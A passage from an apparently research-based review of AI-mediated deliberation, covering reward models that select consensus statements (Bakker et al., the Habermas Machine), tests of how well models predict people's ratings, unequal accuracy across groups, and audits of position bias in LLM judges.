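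The training method may explain this result. The team chose the fine-tuning examples by their quality ratings and deliberately ignored agreement, so that the drafts would keep taking different stances. Fine-tuning therefore taught the generator to write better, and better writing can move a person from "agree" to "strongly agree" without winning over anyone who objects to the content. The selector uses a separate prediction for each participant, so it can find the draft whose content an objector will tolerate. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a designer who cares about unanimous support should value selection more than the coefficient of 0.12 implies.

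The team also calculated win rates by averaging the group's ratings for each method's statements and recording which method scored higher on each question, ignoring ties. In an additional experiment with 224 participants, the full system beat prompting with three examples 79.9% of the time (73.9–85.6) and prompting without examples 82.0% of the time (76.6–87.5). It beat a 1.4-billion-parameter version of itself 59.4% of the time (52.3–66.7), and the team describe its lead over the unranked 70-billion-parameter generator as similar in size. On that estimate, a group would give the higher mean rating to an unranked draft about two times in five. The ranked statements also beat every baseline when the team compared the lowest rating in each group, although the selector was designed to maximize only the mean.

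The small system beat both large prompted models about three times in four, which shows that training on participants' ratings and then ranking candidate statements can matter more than a fiftyfold difference in size. The result isn't evidence that a small model could have done this without a larger one, because the small system's training data came from the larger model's statements.

Bakker and colleagues also compared the full system's statements with opinions people had written themselves. In new groups of four, each participant rated three of the system's statements and the other three members' opinions. Participants' average rating was higher for the statements than for the opinions 78% of the time (75–80), and they rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time (61–69). On new topics, the figures were 76% (74–79) and 59.5% (56–63). People wrote the opinions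 to explain their own views and had no reason to seek agreement, so these results are weak evidence of how well a person could write a consensus statement, and no evidence of what the ranking step in particular adds.

### Better fit or better writing

Participants rated the ranked statements higher for quality as well as agreement. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, and that the statements may just have been more sensible or better written. The reason affects whether a simpler selector could replace the reward model, because choosing a draft that suits five particular people requires information about their opinions, while choosing the best-written draft only requires good judgment of prose.

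In one indirect test of this, the team gave the system only three or four of the group's five opinions for some statements, without telling the participants. Participants whose opinions were left out rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower than the others did (0.21–0.73). The difference in quality ratings was 0.10 points and could easily be zero (−0.05 to 0.25). The system was therefore fitting its statements to the people whose opinions it had, not just producing text that anyone would like.

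That result applies to the whole system, however. The generator also received the opinions, and it could account for most of the 0.47 points by itself. To find out what the selector contributed, researchers could have it choose using another group's opinions, which the 2022 experiment did not do. Any ranking gain lost in that condition would have come from fitting the statement to the group, and the rest from picking good drafts.

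### Three formulas, no reliable difference

Bakker and colleagues tested in another experiment whether groups noticed which formula combined the predictions. From the predicted scores, the system chose one draft with the highest mean, one with the highest minimum and one with the highest product, which ranks drafts in the same order as the geometric mean. The team then used the participants' real ratings to compute each group's score for each draft under all three formulas. If the formulas had worked as intended, the draft chosen by the mean would have had the highest real mean, and likewise for the minimum and the product.

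None of the drafts showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison whose interval excluded chance, the draft chosen for its predicted mean had a higher actual minimum than the draft chosen for its predicted minimum, the opposite of the expected result. As a partial explanation, the team suggests that choosing by the mean already helps the least satisfied member, so the formulas tend to lead to similar outcomes.

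Prediction error is another possible reason. The minimum depends on a single prediction, often the one that most underestimates a person's score. It is also distorted more than the mean when different people's predicted scores aren't on a common scale. A designer who wants to protect the least satisfied member might therefore do better using the mean than the minimum, at least until the predictions improve.

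This null result covers small groups, 16 drafts and three formulas that all use the size of the predicted scores. It doesn't show that formulas are interchangeable when applied to real votes, which have no prediction errors to hide the difference. The team didn't test a majority rule, which the Habermas Machine later used.

### Two elections in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine kept the basic arrangement of a fine-tuned generator and a personalised reward model, but Tessler and colleagues changed how the reward model learned and how the system used its output. The new reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the main one of 2022, and learned from participants' rankings of statements instead of pairs of ratings. The team also trained it to predict whether people had judged a statement to be good quality, so that it would reward good writing as well as agreement.

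In the full system, each statement on the participants' ballot had won a separate simulated election among 16 drafts, counted with the Schulze method. Participants rated and ranked these winners, and a Schulze count of their rankings determined which one the group would critique. The generator used the critiques to produce revised drafts, and the reward model took each person's critique as input along with their opinion. After another simulated election and another real one, participants finally chose between the first winner and the revised one.

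With four statements on each ballot, the models would sort through 128 drafts per question and people would read eight, or roughly 1,000 words instead of 16,000. Users of the full system can therefore choose only among statements that the reward model has already selected.

One experiment omitted the participants' shortlist vote. Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and were promised a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members compared the mediator's statement with one Habermas Machine statement that the simulated election alone had selected. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.31 on the same kind of scale as the 2022 results, and the advantage remained after the team controlled for length.

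So a model's choice alone was enough to beat amateur mediators. We can't tell from this comparison whether the machine wrote better or chose better, because it submitted the draft it rated highest out of 16, while each mediator submitted one statement. If ranking added as much here as it had in 2022, between 0.12 and 0.26, it would account for roughly two fifths to five sixths of the lead. That is a rough guide at best, since the models and participants were different, but it shows that even a modest gain from ranking could account for a large part of a model's advantage over people.

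The critique round also helped. In three cohorts with a total of 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of final choices, though this may have been just because they had put more work into it. To check, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people, who all wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked that version's statements higher (coefficient 0.34, controlling for length). Critiques give the selector more information as well as the generator, so some of this gain may come from better selection. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it gave the critiques to both parts or to neither.

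The Schulze method lets a united majority choose the winner, so two rounds of it could exclude minority opinions from the final statement. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by converting opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and measuring where each fell between "agree" and "disagree" on the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. For these questions, the majority rule didn't exclude minority opinions. The analysis doesn't show whether the losing drafts would have given those opinions more weight.

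Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the views other members had held at the start. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over a session, but not in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Better selection of statements might therefore help bring people closer together, but the evidence is correlational. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, even though no simulated election had chosen those statements.

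### Why the later study gives ranking more credit

In three of their cohorts, Tessler and colleagues tested how much the reward model and fine-tuning each contributed. They compared four versions of the system, which used either a fine-tuned or an ordinary generator, each with or without a simulated election. In their 2026 paper, they write that the simulated election was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly. They give no effect size with this summary, so it shows that the election mattered more than fine-tuning but not by how much.

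This appears to contradict the 2022 coefficients, where fine-tuning contributed more than twice as much as ranking. Both findings can be correct, partly because the 2022 comparison measured the ranking step only on a fine-tuned generator. A crossed design also measures it on an ordinary generator, whose drafts may vary more and so give the selector more to choose from.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an ordinary generator's drafts get a mean rating of 4.0 and differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Fine-tuning raises the mean to 4.5 and makes the drafts more uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A selector whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with people's ratings chooses among 16 drafts. The ranking-gain formula then gives these average ratings:

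| Generator | Random draft | Chosen from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.71 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.50 | 4.85 |

Fine-tuning first and then adding ranking, as in the 2022 comparison, gives gains of 0.50 for fine-tuning and 0.35 for ranking. Averaged over both rows and both columns, the gains are 0.32 for fine-tuning and 0.53 for ranking. Which part appears to matter more therefore depends on how the gains are calculated, even for the same system. The effects partly overlap because both fine-tuning and ranking get rid of bad drafts, so whichever is added second has fewer left to remove.

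Which component is "most responsible" can also depend on the measure. In the 2022 data, fine-tuning led on the agreement scale and ranking led on unanimity, with the same participants and the same statements. The Habermas Machine's participants ranked statements as well as rating them, and such rankings can magnify small differences. If every member of a group finds one statement very slightly better, its mean rating barely rises, but it wins every head-to-head comparison.

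Finally, the later selector may have been better. Its underlying model was smaller, so any improvement would have to come from the training data or the way the system used the predictions. Participants who rank several statements have to choose between drafts they might have rated equally, and those close comparisons are the ones a selector needs to get right. The 2022 team had discarded any pair of ratings less than two points apart. Switching from the mean to the Schulze method could also have helped, although the null result on formulas gives no particular reason to expect that.

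Together, the two studies support the claim that choosing among drafts with a trained reward model increases endorsement, but they don't establish a single figure for the increase. The 2022 estimates are the firmer evidence on its size because they come with standard errors and a second sample. They suggest the gain is modest on average and more noticeable when a group is one person short of agreement.

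### The missing comparison between a model and a vote

Neither study tested how the model's choice compares with the group's own, which a designer deciding whether to let a model choose would want to know. In the 2022 study, participants rated statements but never voted to select one. In the Habermas Machine experiments they did vote, but when the full system supplied the whole ballot, every statement on it had already won a simulated election. In rounds that compared versions of the system, the ballot also included drafts that no simulated election had selected, and such a draft could win the vote. Even in those rounds, participants did not see the drafts that had lost the simulated election, so they never chose from the same unranked set as the model.

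Tessler and colleagues' public data could answer part of the question. Participants rated every statement they ranked, so on ballots where every statement had won a simulated election, one can compare the ratings of the statement that won the participants' vote with the average for all statements on the ballot. The difference would estimate how much the vote adds after a model has made the shortlist. The estimate would be somewhat too high, because a participant who happens to feel generous towards one draft will both rank it and rate it higher, so part of the winner's advantage would be due to chance.

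A direct experiment could avoid this by using double ratings, as Bakker and colleagues did. The group would rate a set of unranked drafts twice. The first ratings would serve as the vote, the model would choose from the same set, and the second ratings would show which winner people endorsed more. In a third condition, people would vote on four statements shortlisted by the model, to test whether shortlisting is worthwhile when people make the final decision anyway. In the earlier theoretical example, shortlisting nearly doubled the gain from a vote on four statements, and a difference that large should be easy to detect.

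The gap between the model's choice and the vote might be much smaller, but an experiment of a realistic size could still detect it. Suppose the difference between the two winners' mean ratings varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The three main Habermas Machine cohorts completed 1,047 rounds. If those rounds were independent, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. The amount of reading is a bigger problem than the sample size. Sixteen statements take much longer to read than four, especially when people have to rate them all twice, and tired participants would make the vote look worse than it is.

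Such an experiment would also have to specify what kind of model chooses among the statements. The selectors in both studies were trained on ratings or rankings from large numbers of people in the United Kingdom, and the studies' participants came from the same country and discussed similar questions. Most groups that want to use a model judge have no such data. The Habermas Machine's small reward model appeared to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024 that the team only prompted, so the gains in these studies may not carry over to a general model that is only given instructions.

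## Prediction tests: how often models match people's actual ratings

Researchers can test a selector's predictions without running a new deliberation. From a set of people who have already rated several statements, they hide one person's rating of one statement and give the model the other information it would normally have about that person, such as a written opinion. The model predicts the hidden rating, and the researchers repeat this for every person and statement. The test is also relevant to agents that vote on their users' behalf, because they depend on the same kind of prediction.

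The share of pairs a model orders correctly is a more useful score than the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, because choosing a statement depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact values. For two statements that a person rated differently, the model is correct if it gives the higher score to the one the person preferred. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Even an ideal model would fall short of 100%, because people are not fully consistent. If participants reverse their order on one pair in ten when they rate the same statements again, a model that perfectly predicted their settled opinions would score about 95%.

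### Right about a person, wrong about the group

High accuracy for individuals doesn't guarantee that a model can name the group's winner. Suppose a model orders two drafts correctly for any given person 70% of the time, with independent errors, and a group of five chooses between the drafts by majority:

| True vote | Chance that the predicted majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 84% |
| 4 to 1 | 73% |
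| 3 to 2 | 58% |

The model predicts a group's majority more accurately than it predicts individual ratings when the group agrees, and less accurately when the group is split, because one wrong prediction can reverse a 3–2 vote. At the same 60–40 split, accuracy rises with group size, from about 80% in a group of 100 to more than 99% in a group of 1,000.

That improvement disappears if the errors go in the same direction. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which reconstructs election results from demographic profiles, cites benchmarks in which models simulate individual survey answers with only 30–40% accuracy. It says the group totals are better because individual errors only need to be sufficiently uncorrelated across parties. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) used the same approach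 for politicians, predicting individual members' votes with a weighted F1 score of about 0.79 (1 would be perfect) and adding up the predictions to estimate each political group's position. Members of a parliamentary group often vote together, so they are probably easier to predict than private citizens reacting to a new compromise.

In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) measured individual and group accuracy on the same data. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals from a list of 67. The team fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants and predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4%.

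To measure the group's preferences, they calculated how often each proposal won its comparisons. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75%. In the ranking-gain formula, the correlation *r* rose from 0.55 to 0.87, so the gain from choosing the proposal with the highest estimate would be more than 50% larger. However, the proposals were 67 different policies rather than drafts on a single question, so the gain for a selector could be much smaller.

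Gudiño and colleagues found that the majority prediction of the six models was no better than a single model's, so the models probably got many of the same choices wrong. This is partly unavoidable, because they were all given the same few facts about each person.

A model can miss the best draft but still pick one that people rate almost as highly. If the best draft has a true mean rating of 5.1 and the model picks one at 5.0, the prediction counts as a miss. A complete test would therefore report both how often the model picks the best draft and, when it doesn't, how much lower the mean rating of its pick is.

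### A test on abortion policy

Fish and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests for their work on representative slates of statements. In August 2024, they asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion. Participants took a median of 26 minutes to write their answers. They then rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", and explained every rating.

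GPT-4o predicted each of these ratings from the person's written answers, their ratings of the other four statements, and the reasons they gave. The team prompted it for a single digit from 0 to 6, then averaged all seven digits weighted by the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. This gives fractional scores and so avoids most ties. They did this for all 500 combinations of person and statement.

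The model ordered pairs of ratings as follows:

| Pairs compared | Ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| All pairs with different ratings | 86.7% |
| Two statements, same participant | 87.4% |
| Two participants, same statement | 83.3% |

The 87.4% figure is the most relevant to a selector that turns predictions into ballots, because a ballot only compares statements for one person. The model also predicted which of two participants would like a statement more, with 83.3% accuracy. A model that predicted only how popular each statement was in general would have scored 50% on those pairs, because its prediction would have been the same for both participants.

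The test favoured the model. Before the survey, GPT-4o wrote the five example statements to express distinct positions. On a topic like abortion, a person's ratings of four such statements help a lot in predicting the fifth. Someone who gives the highest rating to a statement for legal abortion will rarely do the same for one that calls for a ban. Fish and colleagues compare their results with the 50% that a constant prediction would get, which is easy to beat here. A formula that used only the other four ratings would be a harder baseline, and comparing the model with it would show how much the model learns from what people write.

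### Why similar drafts are harder to order

A selector has to choose among drafts that one generator wrote from the same opinions. These are harder to rank than five deliberately distinct positions because they differ much less. In the abortion test, the model rarely got the order wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart, so its mistakes were mostly on close pairs.

A simple model gives a rough idea of the effect. Let ρ be the correlation between the predicted and true differences in one person's ratings of two statements. If both differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of ordering a pair correctly is

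P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 87.4% corresponds to ρ = 0.92. Now keep the prediction errors the same size and make the statements more alike, so that people's true ratings of them differ less:

| Spread of the true differences | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| As in the abortion test | 87% |
| Half as large | 78% |
| A quarter as large | 67% |
| A tenth as large | 57% |

The same model could therefore score very well on a published test and do only slightly better than guessing on the drafts it has to choose among. The table may understate how well the model ranks these drafts, because a model that misjudges one draft will often misjudge a near-copy in the same way, and shared errors don't affect the order. It may also overstate it, if a small change of wording, such as "should" instead of "could", matters to people more than the model predicts. Finding out would require a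 test on real sets of drafts.

Survey participants never saw the statements that the system generated from their answers. The test therefore measured only how well GPT-4o predicted ratings of the examples. The team had to assume that it did about as well on the statements they used it to choose.

Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had GPT-4o write consensus statements for each group. A single generated statement had a higher minimum rating than all four members' own statements in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%. The comparison was circular because the same model predicted every rating and picked the best of the four. A selector tends to pick drafts that it overrates, so the true gain from picking was probably smaller.

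### What the fresh sample confirmed

Fish and colleagues collected real ratings for their final slate of five statements. Another 100 US residents rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in a single step from all the original answers. For each slate, the team then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| Result | Full process | Slate written directly by GPT-4o |
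|---|---|---|
| Assigned statement captures my view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Less than "well" | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Mean rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The 84% is good evidence that the slate covered most people's views, but much weaker evidence that the selector works. The team matched people with statements using the participants' real ratings, so the model never had to predict what anyone in the new sample would like. Each person also had five chances of finding a suitable statement. The average rating across all ten statements and participants was only 2.74, which shows how much of the final score came from matching people with the right statement. A group that needs one common position can't benefit from such matching.

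The comparison with the directly written slate comes closer to isolating the selector's effect, but the full process also grouped similar participants and wrote statements for each cluster. Its lead could therefore come from better drafts as much as from better choices among them. The lead is also small. Six people in a hundred is about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent, although the uncertainty is probably lower because the same people rated both slates. Testing the selector alone would have required keeping the drafts fixed and replacing the model's choices with random ones.

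### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with their small reward model at predicting how participants ranked draft statements. They gave Gemini the question and a participant's opinion, then either had it rank all the drafts together or ranked them by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording. Both methods did better than chance, but the reward model was more accurate at predicting both individual rankings and the results of simulated elections. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reward model's training on human preferences for this task.

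The result shows that task-specific data outweighed a very large difference in model size, at least for models of 2024, but not that small models understand people better.

Gemini's result also matters for methods that use a text's probability to measure how much a person would like it. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each participant by a language model given their opinion or trained on their preferences. The participant's score for a statement is the sum of the log probabilities this model gives each successive word or word fragment. They then search for the statement that makes the lowest participant score as high as possible. A statement can sound like something a person would write without being the compromise they would choose, so designers would need to test these scores against people's ratings before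 relying on them.

The closest study to a repeat with newer models is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduces a trained judge called DeliberationJudge. The team asked 300 people in the United States for their opinion on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary and compared it with another. They judged whether the summary represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

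DeliberationJudge is a small model that reads the question, one person's opinion and one summary, the same inputs a personalised reward model uses. The team trained it on 3,600 of the annotations and tested it on the other 900. They also asked GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025, to score the same items, with three or five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows rank correlations between the models' scores and people's own judgments on the two dimensions closest to endorsement, using the better of the two prompts for each general model.

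| Judge | Represents my perspective | Approve for policy use |
|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The trained judge was still slightly ahead on these measures. Its lead was much larger on informativeness, where it reached 0.44 and neither general model got above 0.18. For policy approval, the Pearson correlations were 0.42 for DeliberationJudge and 0.36 for GPT-5. If the formula for ordering pairs applies, they would order about 64% and 62% of random pairs correctly. These pairs mix different people, summaries and questions, so accuracy within one person's ballot could be higher or lower. Only one person annotated each item, and only once, so it is impossible to say how close either model came to the limit set by people's own inconsistency.

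DeliberationJudge may also have had an advantage in this test. Six people rated each summary, and the team split the annotations at random, so nearly every summary in the test would also have appeared in training with other people's ratings. Unlike the prompted models, DeliberationJudge could have learned from those ratings which summaries were popular without learning what kind of person likes them.

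DeliberationJudge did much worse on new topics. The team collected new opinions, summaries and annotations for two further questions, on phones in schools and flexible working. The model's correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for how well a summary represented their perspective, and from 0.38 to 0.23 for policy approval. The much larger GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the same data, also dropped, from 0.29 to 0.16 and from 0.18 to 0.06. Ten questions are probably too few to teach a model what people like in general. By contrast, the selector built by Bakker and colleagues improved results at least as much on topics held back from its training as on familiar ones.

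The team don't report how the prompted models did on the two new questions. Those models weren't trained on the original ten, so the change of topic should have hurt their predictions less. If GPT-5 stayed near 0.3, it would have done better than the trained judge on the new questions. A small trained model may therefore not be the better choice for a designer who has a few thousand ratings on unrelated subjects, particularly as general models have continued to improve since these tests.

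Group-level accuracy was harder to establish. The team ranked the five models that had written the summaries by their average scores, first using DeliberationJudge's scores and then using people's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for policy approval and 0.60 for representing people's perspectives. With only five models to rank, a random order would reach 0.60 or more about 17% of the time, so the second correlation is weak evidence that the judge can identify the summary a group feels best represents it.

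Information about the individual may matter as much as whether the model is trained or prompted. GPT-4o's high accuracy in the abortion test came from a prompt that included four of the person's own ratings. Gudiño and colleagues similarly found that predictions improved their estimates of group preferences more when the models had learned from some of the same people's choices than when they had only demographic details. The studies' topics and statements differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest an easier option for groups without a training set, which is to have each participant rate a few sample statements before the model ranks the drafts.

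### Whose ratings the model gets wrong

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. All six models that Gudiño and colleagues tested predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives' and centrists', and college-educated participants' choices more accurately than other people's. Most of the volunteers were liberal, but the differences remained when the team retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. The text the models were originally trained on may represent educated liberals better. Liberals in this sample may also have made more uniform choices, which would be easier for any method to predict. Accuracy differed only slightly by age, and whether men's or women's choices were predicted more accurately depended on the model.

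Predictions may also be worse for people who write in non-standard English or another language, or who find it hard to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues warn of this, citing earlier research on language models. They report that the Habermas Machine worked as well for a demographically representative UK sample as for the online volunteers it was trained on, but they call for tests on particular subgroups. A good overall result doesn't rule out poor predictions for a small group. If a model orders 75% of pairs correctly for most people but does no better than chance for 5% of them, its average falls by just over one percentage point.

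Models are also likely to predict ratings less accurately from short opinions. Participants in the abortion survey wrote between 57 and 868 words, not counting the reasons for their ratings, while Bakker and colleagues accepted opinions of 10 to 200 words. Someone who writes ten words against a policy tells the model which side they are on but not which compromises they could accept. The high accuracy in the abortion survey may therefore not apply to a quick online consultation, or to the people who write least in one.

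The evidence on minority views is harder to interpret. The DeliberationJudge team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of its questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked respondents whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The judge's scores for how well summaries represented those who said yes were lower than for everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The team concludes that summaries neglect minority opinions, but these respondents never rated the summaries. The gap could also arise if DeliberationJudge underestimates how well they would feel represented, in which case using it to select drafts would rule out ones that the minority would have accepted.

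Unequal accuracy can change the winner even when the average looks acceptable. Suppose three people in a group of five prefer draft X, two prefer draft Y, and the model's errors are independent:

| Accuracy for the three | Accuracy for the two | Average accuracy | Chance that X wins the predicted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 62% |
| 60% | 90% | 72% | 30% |

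In the last row, the model predicts most individual preferences correctly, yet the draft that the majority opposes wins 70% of the time. In effect, the people whose preferences the model predicts best have gained votes from the others. In practice, the errors may also be biased in one direction, because a model with little information about a person may predict the most common opinion. This makes dissenters look like members of the majority and the group look more united than it is.

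Under the highest mean rule, people can lose influence even if the model never gets their preferences backwards. Suppose three people prefer X by one point each and two prefer Y by two points each. Y has the higher total by one point and should win. But if the model's predictions for the two are uncertain and show them preferring Y by only one point each, X wins instead. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could account for uncertainty by averaging over a person's possible preferences instead of relying on a single guess. This makes sense for maximising expected agreement, but it tends to pull the predictions for poorly understood people towards the middle, which gives them less say in the result. They also acknowledge that better aggregation can't fully correct a biased reward model.

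They also propose showing participants the model's predictions and letting them make corrections, and asking further questions when the predictions are uncertain. Both would direct more effort to the participants whose preferences the model predicts least well. The corrections would also supply the missing test data, because each one pairs a real preference with the model's wrong prediction. But participants who write little may be the least likely to check predicted rankings, so designers would need to track who makes corrections as well as how many they receive.

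## Bias audits: order and length of the candidate statements

A prediction test shows how often a selector gets people's ratings wrong, but not why. Bias audits test one possible cause at a time by changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of two drafts.

Position bias can arise only if the selector sees several drafts at once. A model judge, or an agent that ranks all the candidates on a user's behalf, can favour the first of two drafts or the last in a list of 16. A personalised reward model scores one draft at a time, so order can't affect it. Any of these models can favour long drafts. A formula that combines votes or predictions adds neither bias, but any bias already in them can affect its result.

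Order and length may both bias people's votes. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared chatbot answers in seven languages. When they had a preference, they chose the first answer 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. Order may have influenced them, or the first answer may have been better more often. Bakker and colleagues randomized the order of their drafts, so no draft could benefit consistently from its position.

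Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, credits Zheng and colleagues with identifying both biases in 2023. Their work also introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that researchers still use to test model judges.

### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, researchers show a judge the same two drafts twice, with the order reversed the second time. The verdict is stable if the judge picks the same draft both times, and determined by the order if it picks the same slot. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

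A judge can have a high flip rate without favouring either slot overall. Mikhailov and colleagues scored each judge's lean from −1 (always the second slot) to +1 (always the first). Qwen3-32B scored −0.01, but 32% of its verdicts changed when the statements swapped places, because it favoured the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

Some verdicts can change even without a swap, so an audit also needs a rerun in the original order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran both tests on four small open models in *Will the Judge Flip?*. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the statements changed between 19 and 47. However, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two other judges' verdicts varied between runs even with fixed settings.

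A consistent judge can still be badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself across reruns, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias of 21 judges, with one position winning 69% of the time.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate a judge's preference for a draft from its preference for a slot. Score a verdict +2 if the judge finds the text in the first slot much better, +1 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if it prefers the second. Let *q* be its preference for draft X over draft Y, and *b* its preference for the first slot. The two verdicts are then

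v₁ = q + b (X first) and v₂ = −q + b (Y first),

so *q* is half their difference and *b* is half their sum. If the judge finds X much better when X comes first (+2) but declares a tie when Y comes first (0), both *q* and *b* equal 1. A DeepSeek judge in the study had an average *b* of −0.33, a lean towards the second slot, although it declared a tie 95.8% of the time when both slots held the same text. A test that used only identical texts could have missed the bias.

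Sixteen drafts have too many possible orders to test them all, but an audit can instead rotate the list, moving every draft one place along on each pass, until each draft has been in each place once. Averaging a draft's ranks over the 16 passes cancels any fixed advantage of a place, and averaging the ranks by place shows how large the advantage is. Reversing the list is a weaker test because it moves the eighth draft only to ninth place, so a judge that favoured both ends of the list over the middle could give the same ranking twice. For statements of 126 words, the judge reads about 32,000 words of drafts over the 16 passes, roughly half as many as it would read when comparing all 120 pairs in both orders.

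When a model ranks the drafts separately for each participant, designers can reduce position bias without extra model calls by shuffling the list for each one. If every prompt lists the drafts in the same order, the draft in the favoured slot has an advantage in every ranking. Separate shuffles make this error independent across participants. Suppose the slots' effects vary as much as the drafts' true approval does, and the model makes no other errors. With 100 participants and 16 drafts, the earlier formula gives a ranking gain of 1.25*s* with one fixed order and 1.76*s* with separate shuffles.

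### How often verdicts change

Flip rates depend heavily on the judge and the texts. Norman and colleagues measured them for 16 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose pairs each have one objectively correct answer. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates could differ in normal use. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or inexpensive models.

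| Study | Judges | Texts | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 16, small to frontier | MT-Bench | median 9% |
| Norman and colleagues | the same 16 | JudgeBench | median 17% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 12, small to large | Chatbot answers, seven languages | mean 35%, lowest 13% |
| Shaik and colleagues | 4 small open models | MT-Bench | 17–38% |
| Shaik and colleagues | the same 4 | JudgeBench | 32–50% |
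| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | 3 small or inexpensive models | 1,120 answer pairs | 25%, 44% and 76% |

The better judges are now well below the 25% to 50% that Norman and colleagues cite from earlier work. It is less clear that biases in general are still shrinking. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests, including one for position, on judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

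The direction of a model's bias can also change from one test to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues and by Yagubyan. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it favoured the second slot, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so much more strongly. Consensus statements are more like summaries than chatbot answers, so a designer can't assume that a judge's result on MT-Bench will apply to them.

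*WARP* (2026) is more relevant here because its judges compared generated texts about a population's opinions. It counted a pair as a tie whenever a judge's preference changed when the order of the texts was swapped. For Claude Sonnet 4, 46% of comparisons ended as ties.

### Why close drafts are the hard case

With the notation above, a judge reverses its choice when its preference for a slot is stronger than its preference for a draft, that is, when *b* is larger than *q* in absolute size. The same slot preference therefore matters more as the drafts become more alike. Suppose *b* is constant, *q* follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the judge flips on 10% of pairs in a benchmark. If the drafts in a deliberation differ less than the benchmark's texts, the flip rate rises as follows:

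| Spread of the judge's preferences | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 10% |
| Half as large | 20% |
| A quarter as large | 38% |
| A tenth as large | 79% |

A judge with a good published flip rate could thus still choose largely by position when one generator wrote all the drafts from the same opinions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that swapping the order never changed which of two models won overall, but it acknowledges that one model was clearly stronger, which could have hidden a position effect on near-ties.

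Yagubyan deliberately tested near-equal answers, which two OpenAI models had given average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When the models compared the same answers 50 times in random order, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for that question. The rate varied widely by question. Each judge was perfectly consistent on about a third of the 29 questions, but on eight of them more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. Because the order varied between runs, the 13.6% figure combines position bias with random variation.

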